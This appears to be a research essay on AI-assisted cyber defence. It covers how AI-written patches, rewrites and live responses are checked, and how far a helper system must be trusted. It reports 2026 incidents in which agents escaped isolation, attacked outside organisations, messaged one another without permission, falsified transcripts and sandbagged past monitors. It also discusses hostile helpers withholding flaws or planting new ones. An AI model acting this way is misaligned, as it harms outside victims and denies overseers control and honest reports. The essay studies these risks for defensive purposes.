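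Researchers can test agents by replaying recorded attacks, where they know which alerts were real. This measures recall as well as precision, but a recorded attacker can't change tactics when the agent blocks a connection, as a real one would. A simulated network with a live attacker, human or AI, solves this problem, although it may lack the ordinary activity that causes false alarms. A company could also have an agent recommend actions on its real network without letting it carry them out, then compare the recommendations with what its analysts later established. This would give a realistic estimate of false alarms at little risk, but it would overestimate recall if the agent and the analysts missed the same intrusions.

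## How can a patch or a defensive action be checked without a proof?

Most patches and nearly all live responses go out without a proof, so people have to rely on weaker checks. How much a check can establish depends on the claim. One bad input is enough to show that a program *P* has a flaw, but a patched program *P*′ has to behave well on every input:

*P* is flawed ⟺ *P* fails on at least one input

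*P*′ is correctly patched ⟺ *P*′ fails on no input, and does what *P* did wherever *P* was right

An agent can settle the first claim by providing the input. Tests can rarely settle the second, but they can catch many bad patches.

### Reproducing a flaw

A failing input is strong evidence because anyone can rerun it, but the result is reliable only if the test is run carefully. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, accept an input only if it enters the program the way real data would and the test observes the harm directly. They record each result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A run that times out or doesn't compile is inconclusive, because otherwise a broken build would look like a repaired program. Some flaws appear only when parts of a program run in a particular order, so Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching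 Benchmarks*, run each failing input ten times.

A crash demonstrates a memory error, but if a flaw causes no crash, somebody has to write a test for the harm. For example, an archive might contain a file named "../escape.txt", where the two dots mean "one folder up". After a program unpacks the archive into a folder, a test can check whether it wrote that file outside the folder.

Access rights are harder to check. A test can show that a nurse's account opens the records of a patient on another ward, but the hospital may allow this on purpose, for emergencies. Someone who knows the policy has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw. The same is true when a shop applies two discounts to one order.

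### Checking a patch

People usually run the cheap automatic checks first, so that experts only have to read the patches that survive.

One check is to rerun the input that caused the failure. If it no longer fails, something has changed, but the patch may not be the reason. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the failure must occur before the patch, stop after it and return when the patch is removed. All 23 AI-written patches in its small trial passed. Passing is evidence that the patch stopped the demonstrated attack, but it does not show whether the patch stops other attacks.

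One way to check a patch is to confirm that the old tests still pass. These tests also passed while the flaw was there, so they can reveal only new damage, and only in behaviour they cover. Le and colleagues had several Claude models repair 112 past flaws from 84 open-source projects. For every model, the old tests passed in about 95% of cases or more, so they hardly separated good patches from bad ones.

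**No variant of the input fails.** In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, repaired the unpacking flaw described above. Their patch checked that the path of each new file began with the path of the permitted folder. It compared letters, not folder names, so it accepted the second of these paths because it begins with the first:

```
/tmp/x/target          the permitted folder
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f   the attacker's file
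```

The original attack failed, but this one worked. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later by also requiring a separator after the folder's name.

A fuzzer can alter the original input to look for variants, at least those that crash the program. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) fuzzed programs for 12 hours after AI systems had patched them. For the three systems that usually produced a patch, fuzzing exposed a remaining crash for 12% to 15% of the 178 flaws, even though those patches had passed the first two checks.

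**The patch leaves other behaviour unchanged.** In PHP, a programming language for websites, the range function lists the values between two limits. It crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list. A cautious patch that rejected every mixture of types would stop the crash and pass the old tests. But it would also break working websites, because range is supposed to accept a number together with a number written as text. PHP's developers added a test for this case along with their own fix.

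Le and colleagues use such tests to grade AI patches. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the original failure in 90.2% of cases, but 32.7% of those patches failed the developers' new test. Developers write this test with the fix, so maintainers facing a new flaw don't have it yet. They can instead compare the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs and look into every difference.

**A maintainer can read the patch** and notice that it treats only the symptom. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack a function's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more. In one case it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read outside its memory. The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added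 a check, where the crash occurred, that the value was a list. Other functions could still crash in the same way. And if the first argument was itself a list, mruby would treat it as all 15 arguments and compute the wrong answer without reporting an error.

Wang and colleagues had graduate students in software security read the patches that had survived fuzzing. The students judged that 34 of 153 patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 23 of 152 by Kumushi, the team's own system, treated only the symptom. The team cites a figure of 16 minutes to review one patch. At that rate, one person would need about 34 working weeks to review one patch for each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November 2026.

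### How often do patches pass the tests and still fail?

Three studies from 2026 applied progressively stricter checks to AI patches:

| Study | Stops the original failure | Also passes stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues: 112 flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% pass the developers' new test |
| Shen and colleagues: 213 tasks, best three of 11 agents | over 97% | 75–82% stop related crashes; about half also preserve normal behaviour |
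| Wang and colleagues: 178 flaws, Codex with GPT-5.2 | 97.8%, with old tests passing | 86.0% survive fuzzing; 66.9% also repair the cause, according to expert readers |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause is in a different place from the crash, which makes a superficial patch more likely. GPT-5.2 was also well behind the best models by late 2026. Still, agents in each study did much better on the first check than on the last, and the gap remains with newer models. Among patches that stopped the failure, the share that failed the developers' test fell only from 43.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 32.7% with Opus 4.7.

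Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, because a test can be written to pass only one particular repair when others would also work. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025) had this fault until its developers revised the tests in July 2026. Other errors inflate the agents' scores. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agent patches on an older benchmark were nearly identical to the software developers' published fixes, so the models may have memorized them.

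Human patches are also a less reliable standard than these comparisons imply. Iranmanesh and colleagues found apparent gaps in the official fixes for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities they studied, and developers later closed 14 of these gaps. A maintainer who rejects AI patches because some are incomplete should expect some human patches to be incomplete too.

### Comparing a program with its rewrite

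A rewrite changes far more code than a patch, but people can test it by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, as they did when moving CompCert to Lean.

In *Hardening Linux's C Code*, Klaus (2026) describes how her team at the company Runtime Verification copied C code out of the Linux kernel, rewrote it in Rust with help from AI models and used a fuzzer to send the same inputs to both versions. The code reads the description a USB camera sends about itself, and it had contained two serious memory flaws, one published in 2008 and the other in 2024. To check that the set-up could expose the 2024 flaw, the team put the flaw back into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its memory and the Rust version stopped safely.

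The fuzzer also found a mismatch in how the two versions calculated the size of a video frame:

size in bytes = bits per pixel × width × height / 8

The C code multiplies in 32-bit arithmetic, and the product can be too large to fit in 32 bits. The Linux kernel is compiled with a setting that makes such a product wrap around predictably. The team had compiled its copy without that setting, so the compiler had optimised the calculation differently. With the setting on, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 runs, which exercised 93% of the jumps between pieces of code.

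Even so, both versions were wrong. Suppose a camera reports 32 bits per pixel and a picture of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels. The product is 2<sup>32</sup>, which wraps around to 0, so the driver records a size of zero for a frame of 537 million bytes. Comparing them couldn't reveal this, because the rewrite had copied the mistake. The team noticed it only when they looked at the value itself. The bug didn't let an attacker overwrite memory, but it could make the driver fail. Somebody else had reported it ten days earlier, and when Klaus reviewed that person's patch, it still left one way to reach a size of zero.

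How much do 54,019 matching runs establish? If the inputs had been independent random samples, a standard rule would put the rate of disagreement, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / 54,019 ≈ 1 in 18,000

But a fuzzer's inputs aren't independent, and an attacker would look for the exceptions. The coverage figure is also limited, because a small picture and an enormous one can follow the same path through the code even though only the enormous one causes an overflow.

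A proof of equivalence would remove this uncertainty by establishing that

old(*x*) = new(*x*) for every input *x*

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had agents write faster versions of Lean functions, with accompanying proofs. The agents succeeded for 156 of 189 small functions. Tests alone can be a poor substitute for proofs. The paper cites an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs one optimising system accepted.

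The proof covers only what people can describe in Lean. Ye and colleagues left out functions that read files or use the network, and they still had to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. They also rewrote 40 programs in Lean, but could only test whether the rewrites matched the originals. The rewrites passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. So a proof that a Lean function equals its faster version doesn't show that either one matches the original C code.

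Proving equivalence wouldn't have removed the frame size of zero either. Klaus's team chose to prove safety properties of the Rust version instead. By August 2026 they hadn't finished the full theorem, but they had proved that the code always sets aside enough room for the items it later writes. Setting aside too little room had caused the 2024 flaw.

### Checking a live action

People can test a patch before deploying it, but if an agent wrongly disconnects a hospital's records server, the harm begins before anyone can review the decision. A check on a defensive action therefore has to come before the action or limit it while it happens. Researchers have published much less about such checks than about checks on patches, but studies of coding agents show some of the ways they fail.

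**Narrow permissions** limit what a defensive agent can do. It might be allowed to isolate office laptops but not servers, and to suspend accounts but not create them. A separate program has to enforce these limits, because instructions alone are unreliable. Le and colleagues ran an agent with full administrator rights and told it to look in a certain folder for instructions on building the software. The folder also contained the official fix, and the agent found it and submitted an identical patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues avoid a similar problem by saving a copy of every file that an agent should not change, and restoring any that it changes.

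An agent can choose defensive steps that are easier to reverse. It can suspend an account instead of deleting it, copy a disk before wiping it, or set a block on network traffic to expire after an hour unless a person renews it. But a reversible step may still have permanent effects. If disconnecting a hospital's server delays an operation, reconnecting the server doesn't undo the delay.

**Approval for costly steps.** Asking a person first prevents some mistakes but gives a real attacker more time. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *d* the damage it does per minute, *t* the minutes spent waiting for an answer and *C* the cost of the action. If the person always judges correctly, the agent should act without waiting when

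*p* × *d* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the expected cost of delay and the right side is the expected cost of acting on a false alarm. Take *p* = 9%, as in the earlier example of an agent sorting alerts, and a wait of 15 minutes:

| Action | Damage per minute | Cost of action | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of a false alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | £100 | £100 | £135 | £91 | Act at once |
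| Disconnect the records server | £2,000 | £50,000 | £2,700 | £45,500 | Ask first |
| Block only the server's outgoing traffic | £2,000 | £1,000 | £2,700 | £910 | Act at once |

These figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the block stops the damage as effectively as disconnection would. They illustrate why a narrow action is useful, because the agent can take it immediately and ask about the drastic one afterwards.

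The designers must also decide what the agent does if a check gets no answer. Claude Code sends each command to a smaller model for a safety check before running it. In tests by Le and colleagues, these requests failed because the researchers' server didn't recognise the smaller model's name. Claude Code waited about two minutes each time and then ran the command anyway. That was harmless in a sealed test, but an agent with control of a hospital network shouldn't disconnect a server when its check has gone unanswered.

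People need an accurate record to undo a mistake and find its cause. An agent's own account may be incomplete, so the record should be kept in **logs the agent can't alter**. Le and colleagues found no trace of the failed safety checks in the agent's output, but discovered them in a log kept by the separate server that handled its requests.

### Review by a second AI system

A second AI system can review every patch or proposed action, which few organisations have enough experts to do. Its findings are most convincing when they include evidence that people can check by running code. In P2Patch, one agent writes a patch and another attacks the patched program. An attack counts only if it works when a separate program runs it, so nobody has to rely on the attacking agent's own assessment.

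In 41 of 101 cases, the attacker found a new way past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. Some of the new attacks may have been minor variations on the same attack, since no program checked how different they were. The patching agent then had to block them as well. On average, the final patches blocked 84.7% of a hidden set of attacks that the official fixes also blocked, compared with 78.1% for patches from a single attempt. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, which is still far less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time.

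The remaining 15% or so shows that a reviewer finding nothing is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Both agents in the main test used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a model that overlooks a kind of attack when writing a patch may overlook it again when reviewing one. For example, if both agents treat text as invalid input to PHP's range function, the reviewer will approve the patch that breaks the function. Suppose 20% of patches are wrong. If the reviewer misses a tenth of them, 2% of all patches are both wrong and approved. If it misses half because it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote them, the figure is 10%.

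Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by having three agents rewrite each program with different strategies, because tests written by the agent that did the work "share its assumptions". Other agents write tests for inputs on which the versions disagree, and an ordinary program runs these tests to choose the best version. A single agent's rewrites passed only 68.17% of the same hidden tests, though some of the three-agent method's advantage may come from its extra computing. A reviewer that only gives an opinion is a weaker check. Ye and colleagues cite a system that combined a limited automatic checker with an AI judge and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

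An organisation can test its own reviewer by slipping in patches it knows to be wrong, such as those that expert readers have already found to fix only the symptom, and counting how many the reviewer approves. It should include correct patches too, since a reviewer that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

For live actions, a second AI system is attractive mainly because it is fast. If it answers in ten seconds instead of 15 minutes, the expected cost of waiting in the hospital example falls from £2,700 to £30, so asking first becomes worthwhile even before blocking the server's outgoing traffic. But there is usually no test to run, and both systems see the same alerts, so both may mistake an employee on holiday for a thief. The organisation would learn more by phoning the employee than by asking a third model.

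## How far must the helper system be aligned?

People have to trust the parts of a helper's work that they can't check. They can build safeguards so that less depends on the helper's good behaviour, or look for evidence that it behaves well. How much safeguards alone can achieve varies greatly between defensive tasks.

### Two ways to justify relying on an AI system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these approaches the dependability perspective and the trustworthiness perspective. They focus on the first, which comes from engineering aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems. Engineers in those fields rely on a critical component only when they understand its behaviour almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI systems, which learn their behaviour in training, so they propose surrounding the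 AI with simpler components called guards. A guard checks what the AI does as it runs and intervenes if a check fails. Ideally the guard contains no AI, so engineers can verify it by ordinary methods.

People who take the trustworthiness perspective claim some confidence in the AI itself, on the grounds that its developers have tested, analysed or restricted it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of safety arguments, from those that don't rely on the AI's own behaviour at all to those that rely on it fully. Arguments in between mix the two approaches.

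They doubt that testing alone can earn much credit. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and people know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about one half. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. The chance of no failure in the next *m* hours is then

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

which is one half when *m* = *n*. Aircraft makers have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. They manage because they also understand the design. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI components qualify for this tenfold bonus, because nobody understands them well enough to have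 such confidence beforehand.

The calculation also treats failures as chance events. A helper that behaved well during tests and differently afterwards could pass any number of them.

Guards have a limit too, because they must be able to tell whether an action is safe. If a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, ordinary navigation equipment can detect that it is leaving and override the AI. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which usually takes AI, so it has much the same weakness as the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby call the drone "assuredly guarded" and the car "unassuredly guarded". By this standard, a helper that writes proofs is assuredly guarded, since a proof checker needs only the statement and the proof. A guard that judged live responses to an attack would have to recognise intruders, which is more like recognising pedestrians.

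### Proving, specifying and patching

A helper can be careless, making mistakes or taking shortcuts, or it can be hostile, working against the people who gave it the job. It can be hostile without having goals of its own, for example if it follows instructions that an attacker hid in a file it reads.

Proving a fixed statement requires the least trust. A careless helper may leave the proof unfinished or assume a false axiom, and the checks described earlier catch both. A hostile one might look for a soundness bug. This is a realistic worry, since *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes using an AI model to look for such bugs in several popular verification tools. Of the five tools it names, only one had no confirmed bug. Checking the proof with several up-to-date kernels makes the attack much harder. The helper also needs very little access, because it can work on a sealed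 machine that contains only the code, the statement and a proof assistant.

The helper could still decline to provide a proof. If it claims that the statement is false, people can ask for a counterexample and check it. If it claims only that it couldn't find a proof, they can't tell how thoroughly it searched. They might then weaken the statement to get the project moving, and a hostile helper may have withheld the proof for that purpose. They would do better to try a different system on the original statement first.

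A specification needs more trust. Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks:

- **Intent:** showing that the specification captures the requirements.
- **Correctness:** showing that the program meets the specification.
- **Innocuity:** showing that anything in the program beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people intended. A careless author may forget a requirement, and a hostile one could deliberately omit the requirement that would rule out a weakness it wants to keep. Expert review and tests on known answers catch many gaps, but a hostile author can choose one that reviewers are unlikely to notice. The helper has to read the program, its documents and perhaps confidential accounts of how people use it, but it doesn't need the power to change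 anything.

The danger is greater if the same helper also writes the program, because it can put the weakness where the specification has a gap. Owners can give the two jobs to different systems, but this helps only if those systems can't coordinate. In two of the 2026 incidents described below, agents in separate runs found ways to leave messages for one another.

It is hard to confirm that a patch is harmless. A careless helper may treat only the symptom of a flaw, while a hostile one could repair the flaw fully and add a new one a few lines away. The original failure would disappear and the existing tests would pass, because none of them was written to catch the new flaw. Fuzzing might expose it if it causes a crash. Small patches are safer because a reviewer can question whether each changed line is necessary. The helper needs permission to propose changes but not to install them, so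 someone else can always reject them.

### When a search reports nothing

A helper that searches for flaws needs the code and a copy of the program to run in a sealed environment. People can check each flaw it reports by reproducing the failure. If it reports no flaws, they have nothing to reproduce, and the helper may have missed a flaw or withheld one.

Asking the helper whether it has withheld a flaw isn't a reliable way to find out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately do badly in a test without alerting monitors built to catch this. Withholding a flaw would be the same kind of behaviour.

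The owners can test the helper by planting flaws in the program and counting how many it reports. Suppose they plant 20 and the helper finds all 20. If it finds each flaw with probability *d*, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect score is *d*<sup>20</sup>. To get a cautious estimate, they look for the value of *d* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

*d*<sup>20</sup> = 0.05 ⟹ *d* = 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.86

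They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the helper finds at least 86% of such flaws. If it had missed one of the 20, that bound would fall to about 78%. To show that it finds at least 95%, they would need it to find all of 59 planted flaws, and to show at least 99%, all of 299.

This helps them interpret a clean report. Suppose that before the search there was an even chance that the program contained one serious flaw. With a detection rate of 86%, a clean report reduces that chance to

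(0.5 × 0.14) / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5) ≈ 12%

This reduction is worthwhile only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. People tend to plant flaws they can easily think of, and few would have thought of one like the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Putting back an old flaw is more realistic, but the model may remember it from its training data. Recently found real flaws that are still unpublished would make the best test.

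The helper must also be unable to tell planted flaws from real ones. If it can see an earlier version of the program, it can find the planted flaws by comparing the two versions. A hostile helper could then report all 20, get a perfect score and still withhold every real flaw. Its clean report would leave the chance of a serious flaw unchanged at 50%.

Even a well-disguised test can miss a helper that withholds flaws very rarely. If it keeps back one flaw in a hundred, chosen at random, the chance that any of the 20 planted flaws is among those it keeps back is

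1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%

The test would usually give a perfect score to a helper that deliberately omits a single flaw, which may be all an attacker needs. It therefore measures carelessness much better than deliberate omission.

A second helper can search the same code independently. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second helper found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is

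40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two helpers found 46 different flaws between them, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both helpers miss the same difficult flaws, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives a third-hand account that when one seller of vulnerabilities finds a new flaw, a dozen others using the same models find it within a day or two. If this is true, two helpers based on the same model would be a poor check on each other, but a flaw withheld by one helper might not stay secret for long.

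Where a specification exists, the owners can ask for a proof instead of a search. If the helper searches the program and reports that no message can make it read past the end of its memory, the owners have to trust the report. With a machine-checked proof of the same claim, the helper cannot hide such a flaw in the code the proof covers. This removes the problem of omission for one class of flaw at a time.

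### Answering a live attack

A helper that responds to attacks needs access to private data and control over machines and accounts. A careless helper may disconnect the wrong server, and a hostile one could lock out the human defenders. A hostile helper could also ignore an intruder and record the login as coming from an employee on holiday, which would attract less attention than a lockout.

Narrow permissions can prevent many of the helper's worst actions. An ordinary program can enforce a rule such as "isolate at most five laptops an hour and never create an account" without checking whether an attack is real. But no simple rule can determine whether the helper isolated the right laptops, or whether it should have acted when it didn't.

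Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear power stations handle a similar problem with three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it in an emergency. Only the shutdown system carries the full safety guarantee, but the limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. A company could copy this arrangement by having one AI system respond to attacks, a second review its actions, and a small conventional program cut off the first system's access if it breaks a fixed rule. The second AI system would be worth having even if the company couldn't prove it was reliable.

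The analogy is weaker when the safest state isn't obvious. Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, whereas cutting off the helper during a real attack leaves the intruder free to continue. The intruder can also try to manipulate the helper by leaving messages where it will read them. In the most serious of the 2026 incidents, one agent doubted whether it should take an unauthorised action but went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it "GO". A helper that responds to live attacks therefore has to be fairly trustworthy, however good the guards are.

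| Task | What a careless or hostile helper could do | What checks catch | Access needed | Trust still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proving a fixed statement** | Stop early, add an axiom or exploit a soundness bug | Nearly every false proof | Code, statement and proof assistant on a sealed machine | Very little |
| **Writing a specification** | Leave out a requirement by accident or on purpose | Wrong answers on known examples, and gaps that reviewers notice | Code, documents and users' explanations | Moderate |
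| **Patching** | Treat only the symptom, or add a new flaw | The original failure, damage to tested behaviour and some new flaws | Code, tests and permission to propose changes | Moderate |
| **Searching for flaws** | Raise false alarms, miss a flaw or withhold one | False alarms, but not all omissions | Code and a sealed copy of the program | Little for a reported flaw, a lot for a clean report |
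| **Answering a live attack** | Disconnect the wrong machine, lock out defenders or ignore the intruder | Forbidden actions, but few errors of judgement | Private data, and power over machines and accounts | A lot |

### What agents did in 2026

The table assumes that the helper stays within the access people give it. People can check a proof or a patch without learning what the agent did while producing it. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents had gone far beyond their tasks.

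The largest case began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task.

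*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and another stopped. Whether a helper behaves well can therefore depend both on what it believes about its situation and on how it responds when it learns the truth.

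AISI's *Incident Report* describes a late-July test of seven models in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. This shows that a helper could submit a hostile patch and that ordinary review can stop one.

In September AISI tested for this behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Some attacks continued even after AISI specified which systems were in scope.

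#### How much do these cases show?

All of these tests measured attacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently in September because it noticed signs of a simulation. The rates therefore can't be applied to a helper that writes proofs or sorts alerts in ordinary use. But a helper that searches for flaws does similar work to these agents, and its owners may have to relax some of the same safeguards so it can write exploits.

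Anthropic considers its own case closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is partly convincing, since the models believed what they had been told about the internet. But it doesn't explain the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic also admits that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

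Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of finding no incidents, so a modest test can establish little. But four of the six incidents came from a single scenario whose fictional company had the same name as a real website, so a different set of scenarios might have revealed many more incidents, or none.

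The evidence on whether newer models are better aligned is mixed. Of Anthropic's three models, only the latest stopped by itself, but the company warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks. Both results could be right, because the tests differed and developers may train away the failures they know about while leaving others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. A company that gave Astra control of its network because of OpenAI's result would be relying heavily on the trustworthiness perspective.

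#### Lessons for people who use helpers

The agents at OpenAI had to obtain a piece of secret data, called a flag, from a piece of software, and a program could check their answer. Most already had the correct flag, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Checking the final answer did not prevent the attack.

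The same could happen with proofs. An agent that can't finish a proof might look for a way to alter the checker, or break into another machine to search for an answer. Proving therefore needs little trust only if the agent is properly confined. Confinement is easier for proofs than for most other work, because people can install the proof assistant and its libraries beforehand and then remove the network connection. It matters more as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, although nobody was defending it.

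Impossible tasks seem to make agents more likely to overstep. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Verification also produces an impossible task whenever the statement to be proved is false, so a helper needs an acceptable way to stop and say so. OpenAI is now training its models to do this. AISI's tests suggest that this won't fully solve the problem, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

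People can't rely on the helper's own records either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The true figure could be higher or lower, because there was too much material for people to read and METR used AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. The finding strengthens the case for keeping logs where the helper can't change them.

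Approval also has to come from outside the helper. In AISI's September test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A separate program should block high-stakes actions until a named person has approved them, so that the helper never has to interpret an ambiguous reply.

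Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on it. In hindsight, OpenAI believes that the monitors it now uses, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Staff had seen some warning signs in May, and responders traced suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company now expects responders to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who would let the activity continue, but 700 agents can still do a lot in that time.

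### Must a helper be aligned before it can help?

Using AI to prepare for dangerous AI seems circular. If a system must be aligned before people can safely give it defensive work, they have to solve the alignment problem first. By then attackers may have had capable systems for years, and much of the damage may already have happened. This objection is a particular problem for Karnofsky's argument, described at the start, which assumes that careful developers will have AI systems trustworthy enough to use against dangerous ones.

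The usual answer is that people need less trust in a helper whose work they can check. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* takes this position and recommends paying for tools that check the checkers, because "we cannot trust that the proof generator has our best interests in mind". On this view, an unaligned system can start proving theorems today if people confine it and control both the theorem statement and the checker.

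The reply works well for proofs and reported flaws, because the helper supplies evidence that others can test. It works partly for patches and specifications, where careful review catches many faults but a hostile helper could still hide some from reviewers. It doesn't apply when the helper searches for flaws and reports none, and it applies to very little of a live response.

There is already evidence that AI systems can provide useful help before they are aligned. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test, yet by early November outside experts had confirmed about 6,000 flaws found by Anthropic's models. Those findings are just as valuable whether or not the models that produced them would stay within their limits in another setting.

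A weakness of the reply is that the most easily checked work is no longer the main bottleneck for defenders. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, and models already find flaws faster than people can review and repair them. Defenders are now short of good specifications, reliable patches and reviewers, and an untrusted helper saves less labour on such work because people still have to check its output. AI can start to help before people have good reason to trust it, contrary to the circularity objection, but the objection is partly right that this lack of trust limits how much of the remaining work they can hand over.

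They can also extend trust gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, which engineers can use for aircraft. At first, engineers need confidence only in the first year of flight, which may involve about 100,000 hours, rather than in a billion hours. Testing for 10,000 hours can justify that confidence if they already have good reason to believe the design is sound. The first year's record then helps to justify a second year of flight.

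A company could introduce a live-response helper in the same way, starting with the laptops in one office, but it would have to go more slowly because it would lack the engineers' prior understanding. By the formula given earlier, ten months without a serious failure would make an eleventh good month about 91% likely, but another ten good months only 50% likely. The record also becomes less relevant each time the company extends the helper's powers, since good behaviour with laptops is weak evidence of how it will behave with servers. And the method gives no protection against a hostile helper that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage. To rule that out, the company would need evidence about the helper's aims, which nobody can yet provide reliably.

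## Can AI defence keep up with AI attack?

Attackers don't have to trust their AI systems before using them. If a criminal's agent crashes the wrong server, the criminal loses little, while the same mistake by a hospital's own agent could delay surgery. Attackers also don't need permission to act. Defenders have advantages too, but most help only if fixes reach users in time.

### What favours each side

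An attacker needs only one good flaw, while a defender has to find them all. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, a post from a company that specialises in formal verification, rests much of its argument on this asymmetry. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and a defender's search has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If an attacker searches just as well and independently, the chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed is

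1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 85%

Searches that use similar models may find mostly the same flaws, however. If the attacker finds only a tenth of those the defender missed, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%

The vulnerability sellers mentioned earlier reportedly find the same flaws within days of one another, which suggests that the overlap is large. A large overlap favours a defender who searches first with the best model.

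Defenders can also read their own source code. The security company Aikido analysed 1,000 AI penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. Tests with full access to the source code found seven times as many critical problems as tests with partial information. This figure comes from the vendor's own data. Defenders also lose the advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

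A repair also lasts. Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that attackers can never again use the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox against people who have updated.

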